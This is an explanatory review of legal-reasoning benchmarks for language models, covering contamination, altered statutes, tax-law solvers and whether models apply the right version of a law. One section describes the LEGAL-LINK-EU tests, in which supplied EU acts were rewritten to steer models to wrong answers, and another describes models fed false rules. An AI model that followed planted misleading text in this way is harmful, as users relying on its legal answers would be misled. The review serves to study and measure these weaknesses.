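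If 5% of the answer key were wrong, a perfect lawyer would score about 95%. Stanford HAI reports that 2% to 42% of questions are invalid in nine other benchmarks, but these rates may be too high because the chart's axis is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. LegalBench is not among the nine, so it's unclear how far scores can rise above 88%.

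Stanford HAI also reports results for CaseLaw v2, which has less risk of contamination because it uses American and Canadian court decisions that are newer than most models' training data and whose licences make them hard to collect in bulk. The model receives the decisions and answers questions about them, some of which require comparing several cases or working out a chronology. In early 2026 GPT-5.1 led with 73.4%, and the older GPT-4.1 was second with 69.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was then first on LegalBench with 87.4%, scored 64.8%. Harder questions may account for much of the gap between Gemini's two scores. But models also tended to rely on general knowledge when instructed to use the supplied decisions, which is some evidence for the imitation hypothesis.

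### BLT: finding the right line

To apply a supplied rule, a model first has to find the right words in the text. In *BLT*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested this skill separately, using tasks that a paralegal should get right almost every time. They had noticed that GPT-3, when asked about subparagraph (C) of a tax provision, sometimes answered from subparagraph (D).

"BLT: Can Large Language Models Handle Basic Legal Text?" tested models on transcripts of witness testimony with numbered lines, real sections of the United States Code, and made-up statutes full of invented words such as "roussiont". The models had to quote the text at a given line or subsection, or give the citation for a given phrase or definition. GPT-4o made mistakes on 13% of 15-line transcript pages. In one example, it was asked for line 7 and quoted line 6.

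Short texts were otherwise fairly easy for the better models. With prompts of up to 4,000 tokens, GPT-4 averaged 92.5% over eleven tests, GPT-4o 94.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97.0%. Scores fell sharply on longer texts. GPT-4o averaged 50.1% with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it quoted the right line of a transcript only 10% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 67.1% at up to 32,000 tokens, the longest version it could take.

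The newest models in the study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may have had an advantage because BLT's questions and answers were online before their training ended. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 9,900 examples, its average on short texts rose from 66% to almost 100%, and its score on SARA, a set of tax questions, rose from 54% to 61%. BLT's scores are now more useful as a record of older models than as a guide to those of 2026.

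BLT also included an early altered-law test. The researchers changed one detail in a provision of the United States Code, for example by adding one to a number or replacing "shall" with "may", and asked models for the text as it appeared in the prompt. In 1,000 attempts, GPT-4-turbo gave the old wording 44 times, Claude 2.1 17 times and GPT-4o 10 times. This error is serious, because a lawyer who pastes in an amended statute would get an answer based on the old one, but it was uncommon. When the models failed, they more often quoted the wrong subsection. On short texts, most of them usually copied the amended wording correctly. In this simple task, they mostly behaved as the reference hypothesis predicts.

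### LEXam: Swiss law exams

A law exam requires students to combine the skills that LegalBench tests one at a time. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collects 340 exams that the University of Zurich set between 2016 and 2023. The exams are in German and English and cover 116 courses on Swiss, international and more general subjects. The benchmark has 2,841 open questions with reference answers by professors, and 4,696 multiple-choice questions made by recombining statements from the original exams. The prompt names the course and gives the usual advice on answering a law exam, but it generally doesn't supply the rules, so the model has to recall them.

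Three models (GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3) mark each open answer against the professor's answer, and the lowest of the three marks counts. To check this method, three legal experts marked 50 answers on a scale from 0 to 10. Their marks differed by about two points on average. For each expert, the researchers checked whether the models' mark or that expert's mark was closer to the average of the other two experts' marks. The models' mark was closer for 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert. This is good evidence, though from a small sample, that the models mark about as reliably as a single expert.

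| Type of question | Best | Second | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, out of 100 | GPT-5: 70.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 67.4 | – |
| Four choices | GPT-5: 62.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 58.0% | 25% |
| Sixteen choices | GPT-5.2: 52.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 52.4% | 6.3% |

The newest models in these results date from early 2026, so newer models may do better. The 70.2 isn't equivalent to a student's grade, because each score is the lowest of three marks. The university's rules prevented a comparison with students' real results.

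Each multiple-choice question lists several statements, and the model has to pick the option that correctly identifies which of them are true. Fan and colleagues gave seven models 385 questions with five statements each and varied only the number of options. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.6% with four options and 35.6% with 32. The researchers see the drop as a sign of guessing and reliance on superficial clues, but some of it follows from the number of options. Five statements can be true or false in 32 combinations, so with 32 options the model must judge all five correctly, whereas with four it can often rule out the wrong options after judging one or two. A model that judged each statement independently with 81% accuracy would get all five right about 35% of the time.

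Legal knowledge alone doesn't easily explain some other patterns. Models did worse when a question asked which statements were *incorrect*, although a reader who understood the statements should find this only slightly harder. The drop was especially large for models that reason before answering. Models also did worse on Swiss law than on international law, and on German questions than on English ones, but the questions differed between groups, so the results can't separate the effects of language, jurisdiction and difficulty. Scores were also lower on exams from 2019 onward. Contamination could explain this if older exams were more common in the training data, but Fan and colleagues point out that the mix of courses also changed.

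Zubaer and colleagues reduced the risk of contamination in GPBam by keeping their questions private. They used 81 practice cases from a course that prepares students for the German state examination in public law. The model has to write a full legal opinion, and the reference solutions average 7,080 words, compared with 247 in LEXam. The facts of a case cite four legal provisions on average and the solution cites 52, so the model has to work out most of the governing law itself. Three models mark each opinion, and the median mark is the score. The 32 models tested scored between 4.8 and 76.4 out of 100, and the researchers found no sign that any of them had memorised the solutions. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, though it ranks ninth on LegalBench with 86.97%.

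## Experiments that change the law, the facts or the wording

Researchers test whether a model is using the law in its prompt or relying on what it memorized by giving it law that can't have been in its training data, or by changing law that probably was.

### Invented statutes

For *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme wrote a program that generates statutes full of made-up words. In one statute, section 1001(b) defines a "soultratessly" as any oxideney or chastiles, and section 1001(c) defines a "parkinse" as any portle or frestes. They told GPT-3 that Alexis is a portle and asked whether section 1001(b) applies to Alexis. It doesn't, because portles come under subsection (c). GPT-3 restated the definitions almost perfectly but then concluded that (b) applied.

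On statutes of this size GPT-3 was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 9,000 questions, it made 2,204 errors by saying that a provision applied when it didn't, and only 61 by saying that one didn't apply when it did. Rewriting the statutes as numbered sentences made almost no difference, so their layout wasn't the problem. But accuracy on the simplest statutes rose to 100% when the prompt included two worked examples. On larger ones, with three levels of definitions and three alternatives at each level, it reached only 81%.

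The same researchers also asked GPT-3 to recite 530 real sections of the United States Code from their numbers. It always produced text in the Code's formal style but never the exact wording. When they compared each recitation with every section in the same title, the requested section was the closest match only 8 times. On average, the requested section ranked near the middle, about where it would if the model ignored the section number. This closely matches the imitation hypothesis. However, GPT-3 is several generations old, and later experiments have used harder problems.

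### The SARA tax problems

Models can't have memorized invented definitions, but these are much simpler than real statutes. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) had already introduced a dataset closer to real law, the Statutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA). It contains nine sections of the federal tax code, simplified so that they refer only to each other, and 376 short cases about fictional people.

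In 276 of the cases, the model must decide whether a statement is true, for example that a subsection on marital status applies to Alice in 2012. The other 100 ask how much tax someone owes. Holzenberger and colleagues also translated the statutes and cases by hand into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and a program using this translation answers every question correctly. Guha and colleagues later included SARA in LegalBench. The LegalBench version has 96 tax calculations, according to Sadowski and Chudziak's *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025), so one case changes a model's accuracy on them by about one percentage point.

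Because the tax code is public, a model might answer without using the statute in the prompt. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the true-or-false cases with and without the statute. Its best score with the statute was 71%, and the same kind of prompt without the statute scored 38%. With ten worked examples, however, it scored 57% whether or not the statute was included. GPT-3 could also identify eight of the nine sections from their wording alone, so its training data clearly included much of this law.

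### A quiz for contamination

SARA has been online since 2020, so later models may have trained on its questions and answers. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues estimated how much of the dataset models had seen. They adapted a multiple-choice test from Golchin and Surdeanu's *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) that works without access to the training data.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes four copies of a SARA case, replacing a few ordinary words with synonyms. "Equal to $0" might become "equivalent to $0".
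2. The model being tested sees the four copies as options A to D, with "none of the provided options" as E. It has to pick the exact wording from SARA. None of the copies is the original, so its choices show whether it favours certain letters.
3. The researchers put the original in a position that the model rarely picks and ask again.

They then correct the score for guessing with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

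κ = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

Suppose a model chose option C in 10% of questions when no option was the original, and in 70% when option C was the original. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 0.67, which the researchers would report as 67% contamination.

Their contamination estimates were 90.5% to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro, 67% to 73% for GPT-5.2 at its medium setting, 31% to 37% for GPT-4.1 and 25% to 29% for GPT-4o. They didn't test GPT-5. Models with high estimates tended to do better on SARA's true-or-false cases, but they were also mostly newer and more capable, so the correlation is weak evidence that contamination raised their scores.

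The quiz may also measure familiarity with legal English as well as memory, because a model could pick out the original if the synonyms sound slightly wrong. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling Claude to use only wording that would be natural in a tax statute. A more direct check would be to run the quiz on newly written cases that no model could have seen, but they don't report one.

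### Changing the rules and the facts

Kordjamshidi and colleagues therefore made new versions of SARA, which they call SARA+. One provision in the original dataset sets the tax at "$3,315, plus 28% of the excess over $22,100" for taxable incomes between $22,100 and $53,500. Suppose Alice has a taxable income of $30,000 and this provision applies:

- Her income exceeds the threshold by $30,000 − $22,100 = $7,900.
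- 28% of $7,900 is $2,212.
- She owes $3,315 + $2,212 = $5,527.

If a researcher raises the threshold to $25,000 and changes nothing else, the excess is $5,000, 28% of that is $1,400, and Alice owes $4,715. A model that still answers $5,527 has used the old threshold.

SARA+ has sets with changed rules, sets with changed facts, and sets with both. GPT-5.2 changed only numbers and dates, in both the English text and the Prolog version. Running the Prolog then gave the new correct answers. In the sets with changed facts, amounts such as incomes changed by up to 30%. People checked all the new rules and some of the new cases. In another set, GPT-5.2 paraphrased 172 true-or-false cases that require no arithmetic. The prompt instructed models to treat the supplied statute as "complete and controlling" even if it differed from their prior knowledge.

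These are the percentages correct. In the rows marked "Prolog", the model only translates the facts, and a program applies the rules.

| Test | Original | Facts changed | Rules changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, true or false with numbers | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| The same, Prolog | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| GPT-5, tax sums | 80 | 76 | 77 | 74 |
| The same, Prolog | 83 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
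| Average of 12 models, tax sums | 58 | 53 | 56 | 50 |
| The same, Prolog | 83 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

Paraphrasing lowered no model's score by more than three points, and GPT-5 scored 90% both before and after it. But on true-or-false questions with numbers, GPT-5's score fell 13 points when either the rules or the facts changed and 25 points when both did. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination had substantially inflated the models' scores on the original questions.

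### Did the models remember the answers?

Memorisation is one of several possible explanations for the drop. Another is that the new false statements are harder to spot. In the sets with changed facts, the researchers made each false statement by moving the correct amount up or down by about 1% to 5%. If Alice owes $5,527, a false statement might say that she owes $5,693. A model has to calculate almost perfectly to reject that, whether or not it has seen the original case. This can't be the whole explanation, because the set with only the rules changed keeps SARA's original statements, and GPT-5 scored 85% there too.

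The strong models also had oddly similar scores, with 95% to 99% on the original questions and 83% to 86% on the two sets with a single kind of change. If they had been relying on memory, the models with the most contamination should have lost the most. When the rules changed, Gemini 3 Pro (estimated contamination of at least 90%) lost 15 points, GPT-5.1 (47% to 57%) lost 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (78% to 82%) lost 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore lost less than GPT-5.1 despite its higher estimated contamination. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which had low contamination, lost nothing, but both had started at only 80%.

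A shared ceiling near 85% could mean that about 15 of the 100 questions are faulty or ambiguous. It could also reflect memorisation. If the new rules reversed the correct answer to only 15 questions, a model that repeated every old answer would score 85%. The researchers don't report how many answers changed or whether the models failed on the same questions, and either detail would help distinguish these explanations.

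The results are even harder to explain by memory when both the rules and the facts changed. GPT-4.1 scored 84%, 11 points more than GPT-5, although it was much worse at the tax calculations. GPT-5 also did worse than when only the rules changed, even though changing the facts too should make a model less likely to repeat an old answer, because the case no longer looks the same.

The tax sums are better evidence, because the model has to produce the exact amount and gains little by guessing. Changing the rules reduced GPT-5's score from 80% to 77%, a difference of about three cases. The average for all twelve models fell by only two points, and GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini did better with the new rules than with the old ones. Claude Opus 4 was the main exception, falling from 49% to 30%. If the new numbers affected most of the cases, a model reciting old answers would have failed most of the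 altered sums, so GPT-5 must have read the new rules and calculated with them. The reference hypothesis fits this result much better than the imitation hypothesis, even if contamination raised some scores on the original questions.

### Leaving the rules to a solver

In the Prolog method, the model rewrites the facts in a form that a program can use and doesn't apply the law itself. For example, the original dataset translates the fact that Alice and Bob married on January 24, 1993 into one line for the marriage, one for each spouse and one for the start date. The line for Alice is `agent_(alice_and_bob, alice)`.

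A person has already translated the statutes into Prolog. A program called a solver applies these rules to the facts to work out the answer. If the threshold changes from $22,100 to $25,000, someone updates one number in the rules, and the solver can't use the old one.

The method helps most with models that are weak at arithmetic. GPT-4o got 10% of the original tax calculations right by itself and 82% with the solver. On the altered true-or-false questions with numbers, GPT-5 stayed at 95% with the solver, while its direct answers became much less accurate. But on the original cases that required no arithmetic, its direct answers were right 90% of the time, compared with 81% with the solver. Those cases involve questions such as whether someone counts as a dependent, and translating the text for the solver can lose a detail that is clear in English.

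The comparison favours the solver in two ways. It starts with rules that an expert has already coded, which is half of the work. The answer key also comes from running the same Prolog rules. If the English and Prolog versions of a provision differ, a model that reads the English correctly will be marked wrong, while the solver will still match the key.

The solver's results also cast some doubt on the altered questions. With o4-mini as translator, the score on the tax sums fell from 85% to 69% when only the rules changed. The facts to be translated stayed the same, so the translations should have been about as good as before. Memorised answers can't easily explain the drop, since the solver does the calculation. Some translation errors may not have affected the answers under the old numbers, or the scores may vary from run to run.

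In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested three methods on SARA's 100 tax calculations and showed how much the expert's rules contribute. If the solver returns no answer, that also counts as declining.

| Method | GPT-4.1: right / wrong / declined | GPT-5: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Model calculates the tax itself | 48 / 52 / 0 | 76 / 24 / 0 |
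| Model translates both statutes and facts | 39 / 31 / 30 | 53 / 13 / 34 |
| Model translates facts, with expert-coded statutes and five similar cases | 87 / 8 / 5 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

The models generally got fewer sums right when they also had to translate the statutes than when they calculated the answers directly, but OpenAI's o3 improved from 56 with direct calculation to 75 with translation. With expert rules and examples, GPT-4.1 did as well as GPT-5. Models built for long reasoning sometimes did worse than ordinary ones at this simpler task. DeepSeek-R1 got 40 right, while the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 got 78.

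Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what a company would lose if it filed people's taxes and paid for its own errors. They counted any overpaid tax, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and $270 whenever the system declined to answer, which is about what an average American spends on filing. The estimated cost was $299 per return when GPT-5 calculated the tax itself and about $16 with the expert rules. Requiring two methods to agree reduced errors further. GPT-4.1 made no errors in the 47 cases where its direct answer matched the solver's, but it declined to answer the other 53.

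A tax adviser can also inspect the solver's steps and know that they produced the answer, whereas a language model might have reached its answer in some way other than its written explanation describes.

### Naming an authority and depending on it

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether the authority a model names affects its conclusion. They kept the facts of a case the same and changed the legal question. In their illustrative example, prison staff read a prisoner's medical letters without consent. The model has to decide whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that followed the law would probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

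The experiment covered seven downloadable models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The models followed the instruction to name the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. But on the human-rights cases and a similar set of US Supreme Court cases, changing the authority changed the verdict only 30% to 77% of the time.

These percentages look worse than they are. Each main test had 30 cases, and the correct answer to the original question was "yes" in 15 and "no" in the rest. If the correct answer to the substitute question was always "no", a perfect model would change only 50% of its verdicts. In the comparison of Articles 8 and 3, six of the models changed 31% to 59% of theirs. Sadhu and colleagues recognise this problem and report that the gap remains in cases where the correct verdicts differ. Rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed 14% to 23% of the verdicts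 in the five models they checked, so some of the changes were probably noise.

The study's test with CaseHOLD is harder to interpret. It replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest of the passage unchanged. Models changed their choice of holding in at most 22% of cases. That isn't necessarily a failure, because a careful reader could work out the holding from the rest of the passage and would have no reason to change the answer. The study shows that a correct citation is poor evidence of how a small model reached its verdict, but it included none of the strongest models.

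### Misleading versions of EU law

Researchers can also change a statute to test whether a model notices that something is wrong with it. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) built LEGAL-LINK-EU for *Sycophants in the Courtroom*. It has 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, with 161 on each of seven relationships: an act can repeal another openly or by implication, make it obsolete, correct it, complete it, or extend how long it lasts or what it applies to. The acts date from 1953 to 2025.

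One question asks which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on December 30, 1983. The new Regulation No 3624/83 had replaced the rules for saithe, while herring remained under the older Regulation No 198/83. In one wrong option, the new regulation governs both.

Each model answered the questions from memory, then with the two genuine acts, and then with altered versions of those acts. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and altered the acts to support a wrong answer without stating it. In the fishing example, it added "UNIFORM" to the title, inserted a clause applying the regulation to all fishing voyages after a certain date, and wrote that the regulation replaced all temporary arrangements. It also moved the provisions on herring to a less obvious place.

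Molfetta and colleagues ran a similar test with MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The medical background texts were themselves the work of a model, including the ones that weren't deliberately misleading. These are the percentages correct, and guessing would give about 25% on the legal questions:

| Model | Law: memory | Law: genuine | Law: misleading | Medicine: memory | Medicine: helpful | Medicine: misleading |
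|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |

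The genuine acts raised every model's score substantially, Gemini's by 27 points. The altered acts made six of the seven models score worse than guessing. Altering only part of the text caused most of the drop. GPT-OSS 20B scored 36% when a fifth of the material was misleading and 15% when all of it was.

The researchers conclude that models are especially vulnerable in law, where they depend more on authoritative texts. Their figures support this for the two GPT-OSS models, which kept much of their accuracy in medicine. The other five models scored below 20% on the misleading medical texts, and three of them scored more than six points lower in medicine than in law. So the weakness seems to be general.

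The evidence that larger models are more easily misled is also rather weak. GPT-OSS 120B and 20B had nearly identical scores on the misleading legal texts, and Qwen3 8B did slightly better than Qwen3 4B. Llama was the hardest model to mislead in law, but it also gained the least from the genuine acts, so it may have relied less on the supplied text. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini and the GPT-OSS models ran with low reasoning effort.

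### Changing the format of the answer

Molfetta and colleagues also changed the form of multiple-choice questions on professional law, jurisprudence and international law, and of matching medical questions. Some changes made little difference. Using Roman numerals, removing the labels, always putting the right answer last, or asking for the three wrong answers moved the average scores by at most about six points. Two other changes had large effects:

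| Change | Gemini 2.5 Flash: law / medicine | GPT-OSS 120B: law / medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 / 91.7 | 77.6 / 90.1 |
| "None of the provided options is correct" replaces the right answer | 51.8 / 62.7 | 46.4 / 70.7 |
| Question removed, leaving only the options | 65.4 / 52.2 | 59.8 / 48.3 |

The models often picked a wrong option when none of the options was right, as smaller models did in Demir's test with CaseHOLD. The models also did this in medicine, but their performance dropped more in law.

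More surprisingly, Gemini got 84% of the international law questions right from the options alone, compared with 90% when it could read the question. The researchers take this as a sign that models exploit patterns in the options instead of understanding the law. That may be part of the explanation, and the models may also have seen these well-known questions in training. But if three options misstate international law and one states it correctly, someone who knew the subject could often choose the right one without seeing the question. The result shows that these questions are a poor test of applying law to facts, but it is weaker evidence that the models don't understand the law.

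### When to trust a supplied text

A model that trusts an altered law gets the right answer in SARA+ but the wrong one in LEGAL-LINK-EU. The fishing example shows how similar the two situations are. The altered regulation states that it replaces all temporary arrangements, so a reader who accepted it as law could reasonably conclude that it governed herring as well as saithe. Under the rules of SARA+, that conclusion might be correct.

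The instructions account for part of the difference. Under the SARA+ prompt, the supplied text is the law for that question. The LEGAL-LINK-EU prompt instructs the model to use the texts when they are "relevant and reliable" and to watch for misleading details. The question is about real EU law, so an altered copy has no authority, even if it looks official. A lawyer who doubted the copy would check it against the official publication. The models could not do this, so they could rely only on their memory and on inconsistencies within the text.

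Even so, they used their memory poorly. Gemini answered 70.5% of the questions correctly with no documents and 14% with the misleading ones, so the altered acts must have led it away from the right answer on more than half of the questions. Gemini failed by following the supplied text too readily, whereas the imitation hypothesis describes models that repeat what they have learned.

Similar problems occur outside law. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models false rules about subjects such as physics and history, with several worked examples. The prompt included hints that the rule was, for example, someone's personal theory, and the question called for the real answer. Counting only answers that followed the real rule or the false one, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the real rule 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were much better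 at learning a rule from examples but slightly worse at rejecting a false one.

Li and colleagues then trained four models on both rules that applied to the question and rules that didn't. On average, the models improved by about six points at learning valid rules from examples and by nine at keeping to the real answer when the rule was false. Developers may therefore be able to teach a model to judge whether a text applies without making it worse at following the texts that do.

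## Tests of whether models pick the version of a law that applies

Courts generally apply the version of a statute that was in force when the events took place, even if they hear the dispute years later. Lawyers call this principle *non-retroactivity*.

*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese inheritance dispute about events between 2001 and 2004, with one notarized will and one audio-recorded will. Under the Inheritance Law of those years, a recorded will could not override a notarized one. The Civil Code replaced that law in 2021 and ended the priority of notarized wills, so applying the Code would reverse the result. All the search agents that the researchers compared with their own system made the mistake of applying the Code.

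The principle has exceptions. Under rules from China's Supreme People's Court, a provision of the Code can apply to earlier events if it better protects people's lawful rights, or if the old law had no rule on the point. If a contract dates from before 2021 but the parties are still carrying it out, the Code governs disputes about what they did after the Code took effect. A judge therefore has to decide which event matters legally before comparing dates.

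*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) explains that legal theorists distinguish between a law that is *in force* and one that *applies*. A repealed statute can still apply to events that happened while it was in force. *Transitional provisions* can also temporarily preserve a legal position from before a change in the law. In 2015 South Korea changed its test for which companies count as small or medium-sized, but companies that already had this status could keep it until March 31, 2018. Someone who read only the main text in force in 2017 would have misclassified some of them.

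### TALD-Bench

In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick the version of the law that applies. Their benchmark, TALD-Bench ("Temporal Applicable-Law Determination"), contains 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts applied the Civil Code in half of them and the statutes it replaced, such as the Contract Law, in the other half. The model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and has to list the provisions that apply. The standard prompt doesn't mention timing. The answer key is the list of provisions the court cited.

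Score = (provisions that both the court and the model chose, in the same version) / (provisions that either of them chose)

Suppose a court applied the old provisions on breach, damages and interest. The model lists the old provision on breach, the Civil Code's provision on damages, and a provision on guarantees that the court didn't cite. The two lists cover four subjects and give the same version of the same provision for only one, so the score is 1/4, or 25%. If the model had listed the old provision on damages, the score would be 50%. A model that always picked the right version could still score well below 100%, because the score also depends on finding the same provisions as the court.

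These are the average scores, in percent, of nine models at the reasoning settings used for the main comparison. The last column shows the effect of a short reminder about timing.

| Model | New law governs | Old law governs | Old law, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3 | 13.5 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| LegalOne-8B | 80.0 | 9.3 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-80B | 79.8 | 2.8 | 38.6 |
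| GLM-4.7 | 78.7 | 8.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.5 | 2.0 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6 | 9.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.0 | 14.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 23.7 | 41.6 |

Without the reminder, every model scored above 70% when the new law governed and below 25% when the old law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors were citations of the Civil Code where an older statute governed. The reverse error made up at most 14% of any model's errors.

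Newer models do better, but every one in the test still scored lower on old-law cases than on new-law cases at every setting. On old-law cases, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 41% at its best setting, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 28% and 32%. The test didn't include GPT-6 or Claude Fable.

### Knowing the rule and using it

Huang and colleagues then checked whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge. In each of 50 questions, the model read a provision and chose whether it came from the Civil Code or an earlier statute. One provision lets the descendants of a child who died before a parent inherit from that parent in the child's place. It comes from the old Inheritance Law, while the Code extends this right to the children of the parent's dead brothers and sisters. The models got 88% to 100% of these questions right.

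Another 16 questions tested the rules on when a law applies. One describes a dispute over events that happened before the Code took effect, where no exception applies, and asks whether the old or the new law governs. All nine models scored above 80%.

These questions are much easier than the cases. Each has only two options, so guessing would give 50%. The questions about time also state when the events happened, and the prompt asks the model to recall the relevant rules. There are only 16 questions about time, so a model needed 13 right answers to pass 80%.

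Recognising the version of a law that applies is easier for models than naming it. In *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 with reasoning was right 91% of the time when asked whether a given version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date, but only 59% of the time when it had to name the version itself. In most of the errors across all the models, the statute was right but the version label was wrong or missing, so some of the gap comes from labelling rather than knowledge of the law.

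Missing knowledge therefore can't easily explain a score of 1% or 2%. Weak reasoning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either, because more reasoning had very uneven effects on old-law cases:

- GPT-5.4 rose from 2% without reasoning to 24% at its high setting.
- DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B gained between 7 and 11 points.
- Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 1% and 3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 13% and 15%.
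- The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 2%, while the ordinary version scored 29%, the highest of any model in the main test.

The reminder helped far more. It directed models' attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity, but gave no rule for choosing a version. With it, the score of the reasoning version of Qwen3-80B rose from 3% to 39%. A longer hint that explained non-retroactivity and its exceptions raised the score to 51%. Claude Opus 4.6 gained much less and reached only 16% with the longer hint.

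Hints did little for most models when they answered without reasoning. Even the longer hint raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score only from 1% to 8%, and it lowered the non-reasoning Qwen3-30B's from 29% to 16%. The models seem to need both a hint to consider the date and enough reasoning to work out what the date implies.

Results from a small Korean benchmark fit this explanation. In *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), 100 questions describe a change in the law and ask at what times a court could have reached a given result. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 got 5% right where the old rule governed and 60% where the new one did. Guessing would give 25%, so it was systematically choosing wrong answers under the old rule. With high reasoning, it got 49% and 77%, a large improvement on questions that themselves drew attention to the change.

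Huang and colleagues conclude that models have the necessary abilities but don't use them by default. The hints support this, but the researchers tried them only on old-law cases, where a model that simply switched to citing old statutes would also have improved. The longer hint specifically told models to consider whether the old law applied. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to low reasoning, its old-law score rose from 12% to 41%, while its new-law score fell from 79% to 69%. Some of the gain probably came from a shift towards old law, but the average of the two scores still rose by about nine points, which suggests that the model also got better at choosing the right version.

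Models may prefer new law because they have learned to imitate good legal answers, which cite current law for most questions people ask. Repeating the most common text wouldn't explain the preference, since Chinese courts cited the old statutes for decades.

In other settings, the bias may favor older law. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026), three chatbots often gave outdated answers about a 2018 reform of Indian contract remedies, and the researchers suspect that older judgments outweighed the amendment in training. But only ten questions covered the reform, and Indian courts were still unsure how far it applied retroactively.

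### How much the choice of version matters

TALD-Bench tested each model on four random samples of 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases, a tiny part of the collection. The small samples do not seriously weaken its main result, because the gaps between old-law and new-law scores ranged from 46 to 81 points, while the standard errors were at most about three points.

The labels are a bigger limitation. Two legally trained researchers checked whether the software had extracted the text correctly from about 1% of the judgments, but they didn't check whether the judge had chosen the right law. Judges can make mistakes, particularly where an exception might apply, and they don't cite every relevant provision. Still, judicial error is unlikely to explain a gap this large, because courts would have to be wrong in most of the old-law cases. The equal split between old and new law is also artificial,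 so the scores don't show how often a typical user would get the wrong version.

The tests also don't measure how often using the wrong version would change who wins. The Civil Code kept much of the earlier law, so a model that cites the new number for an unchanged rule can still give sound advice.

*NitiBench+* checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 51% cited law that the legislature had since amended or repealed. In one case from 2014, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a social security payment. The law at the time didn't include siblings among the heirs, but a 2015 amendment added them. A model that relied on the current text would wrongly award the sister the money.

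Such reversals seem fairly uncommon. The researchers gave 13 open models the provisions that the court had relied on, in either their historical or current wording. Using the historical text raised agreement with the court's verdict by only 1.6 percentage points for amended law and 4.5 points for repealed law. It raised the marks for the whole answer by 0.25 and 0.79 out of ten, mostly through better reasoning. Of the 759 questions on amended law, 331 involved only changes of wording, and for those the version made no difference. The effect could be larger for stronger models, because the better models in this group generally gained more.

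Some areas of law are more sensitive to which version applies. Bae wrote a program for the Korean company rules and compared its results with 10,901 yearly records of listed companies' disclosures. Adding a single transitional provision to the program raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%.

Most legal benchmarks can't detect when a model applies the wrong version of a law. *NitiBench+* examined 53 benchmarks and found none that graded whether the model used the right version, although Drozdov and colleagues give an "as of" date in questions where the law may change.

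### Amendments made after training

A model can't have learned about an amendment adopted after its training ended. When Fan, Zhou and colleagues asked models to recite Chinese statutes as they stood in different years, the models did best on versions from about 2021 and 2022, close to the end of their training data, and worse on older and newer ones.

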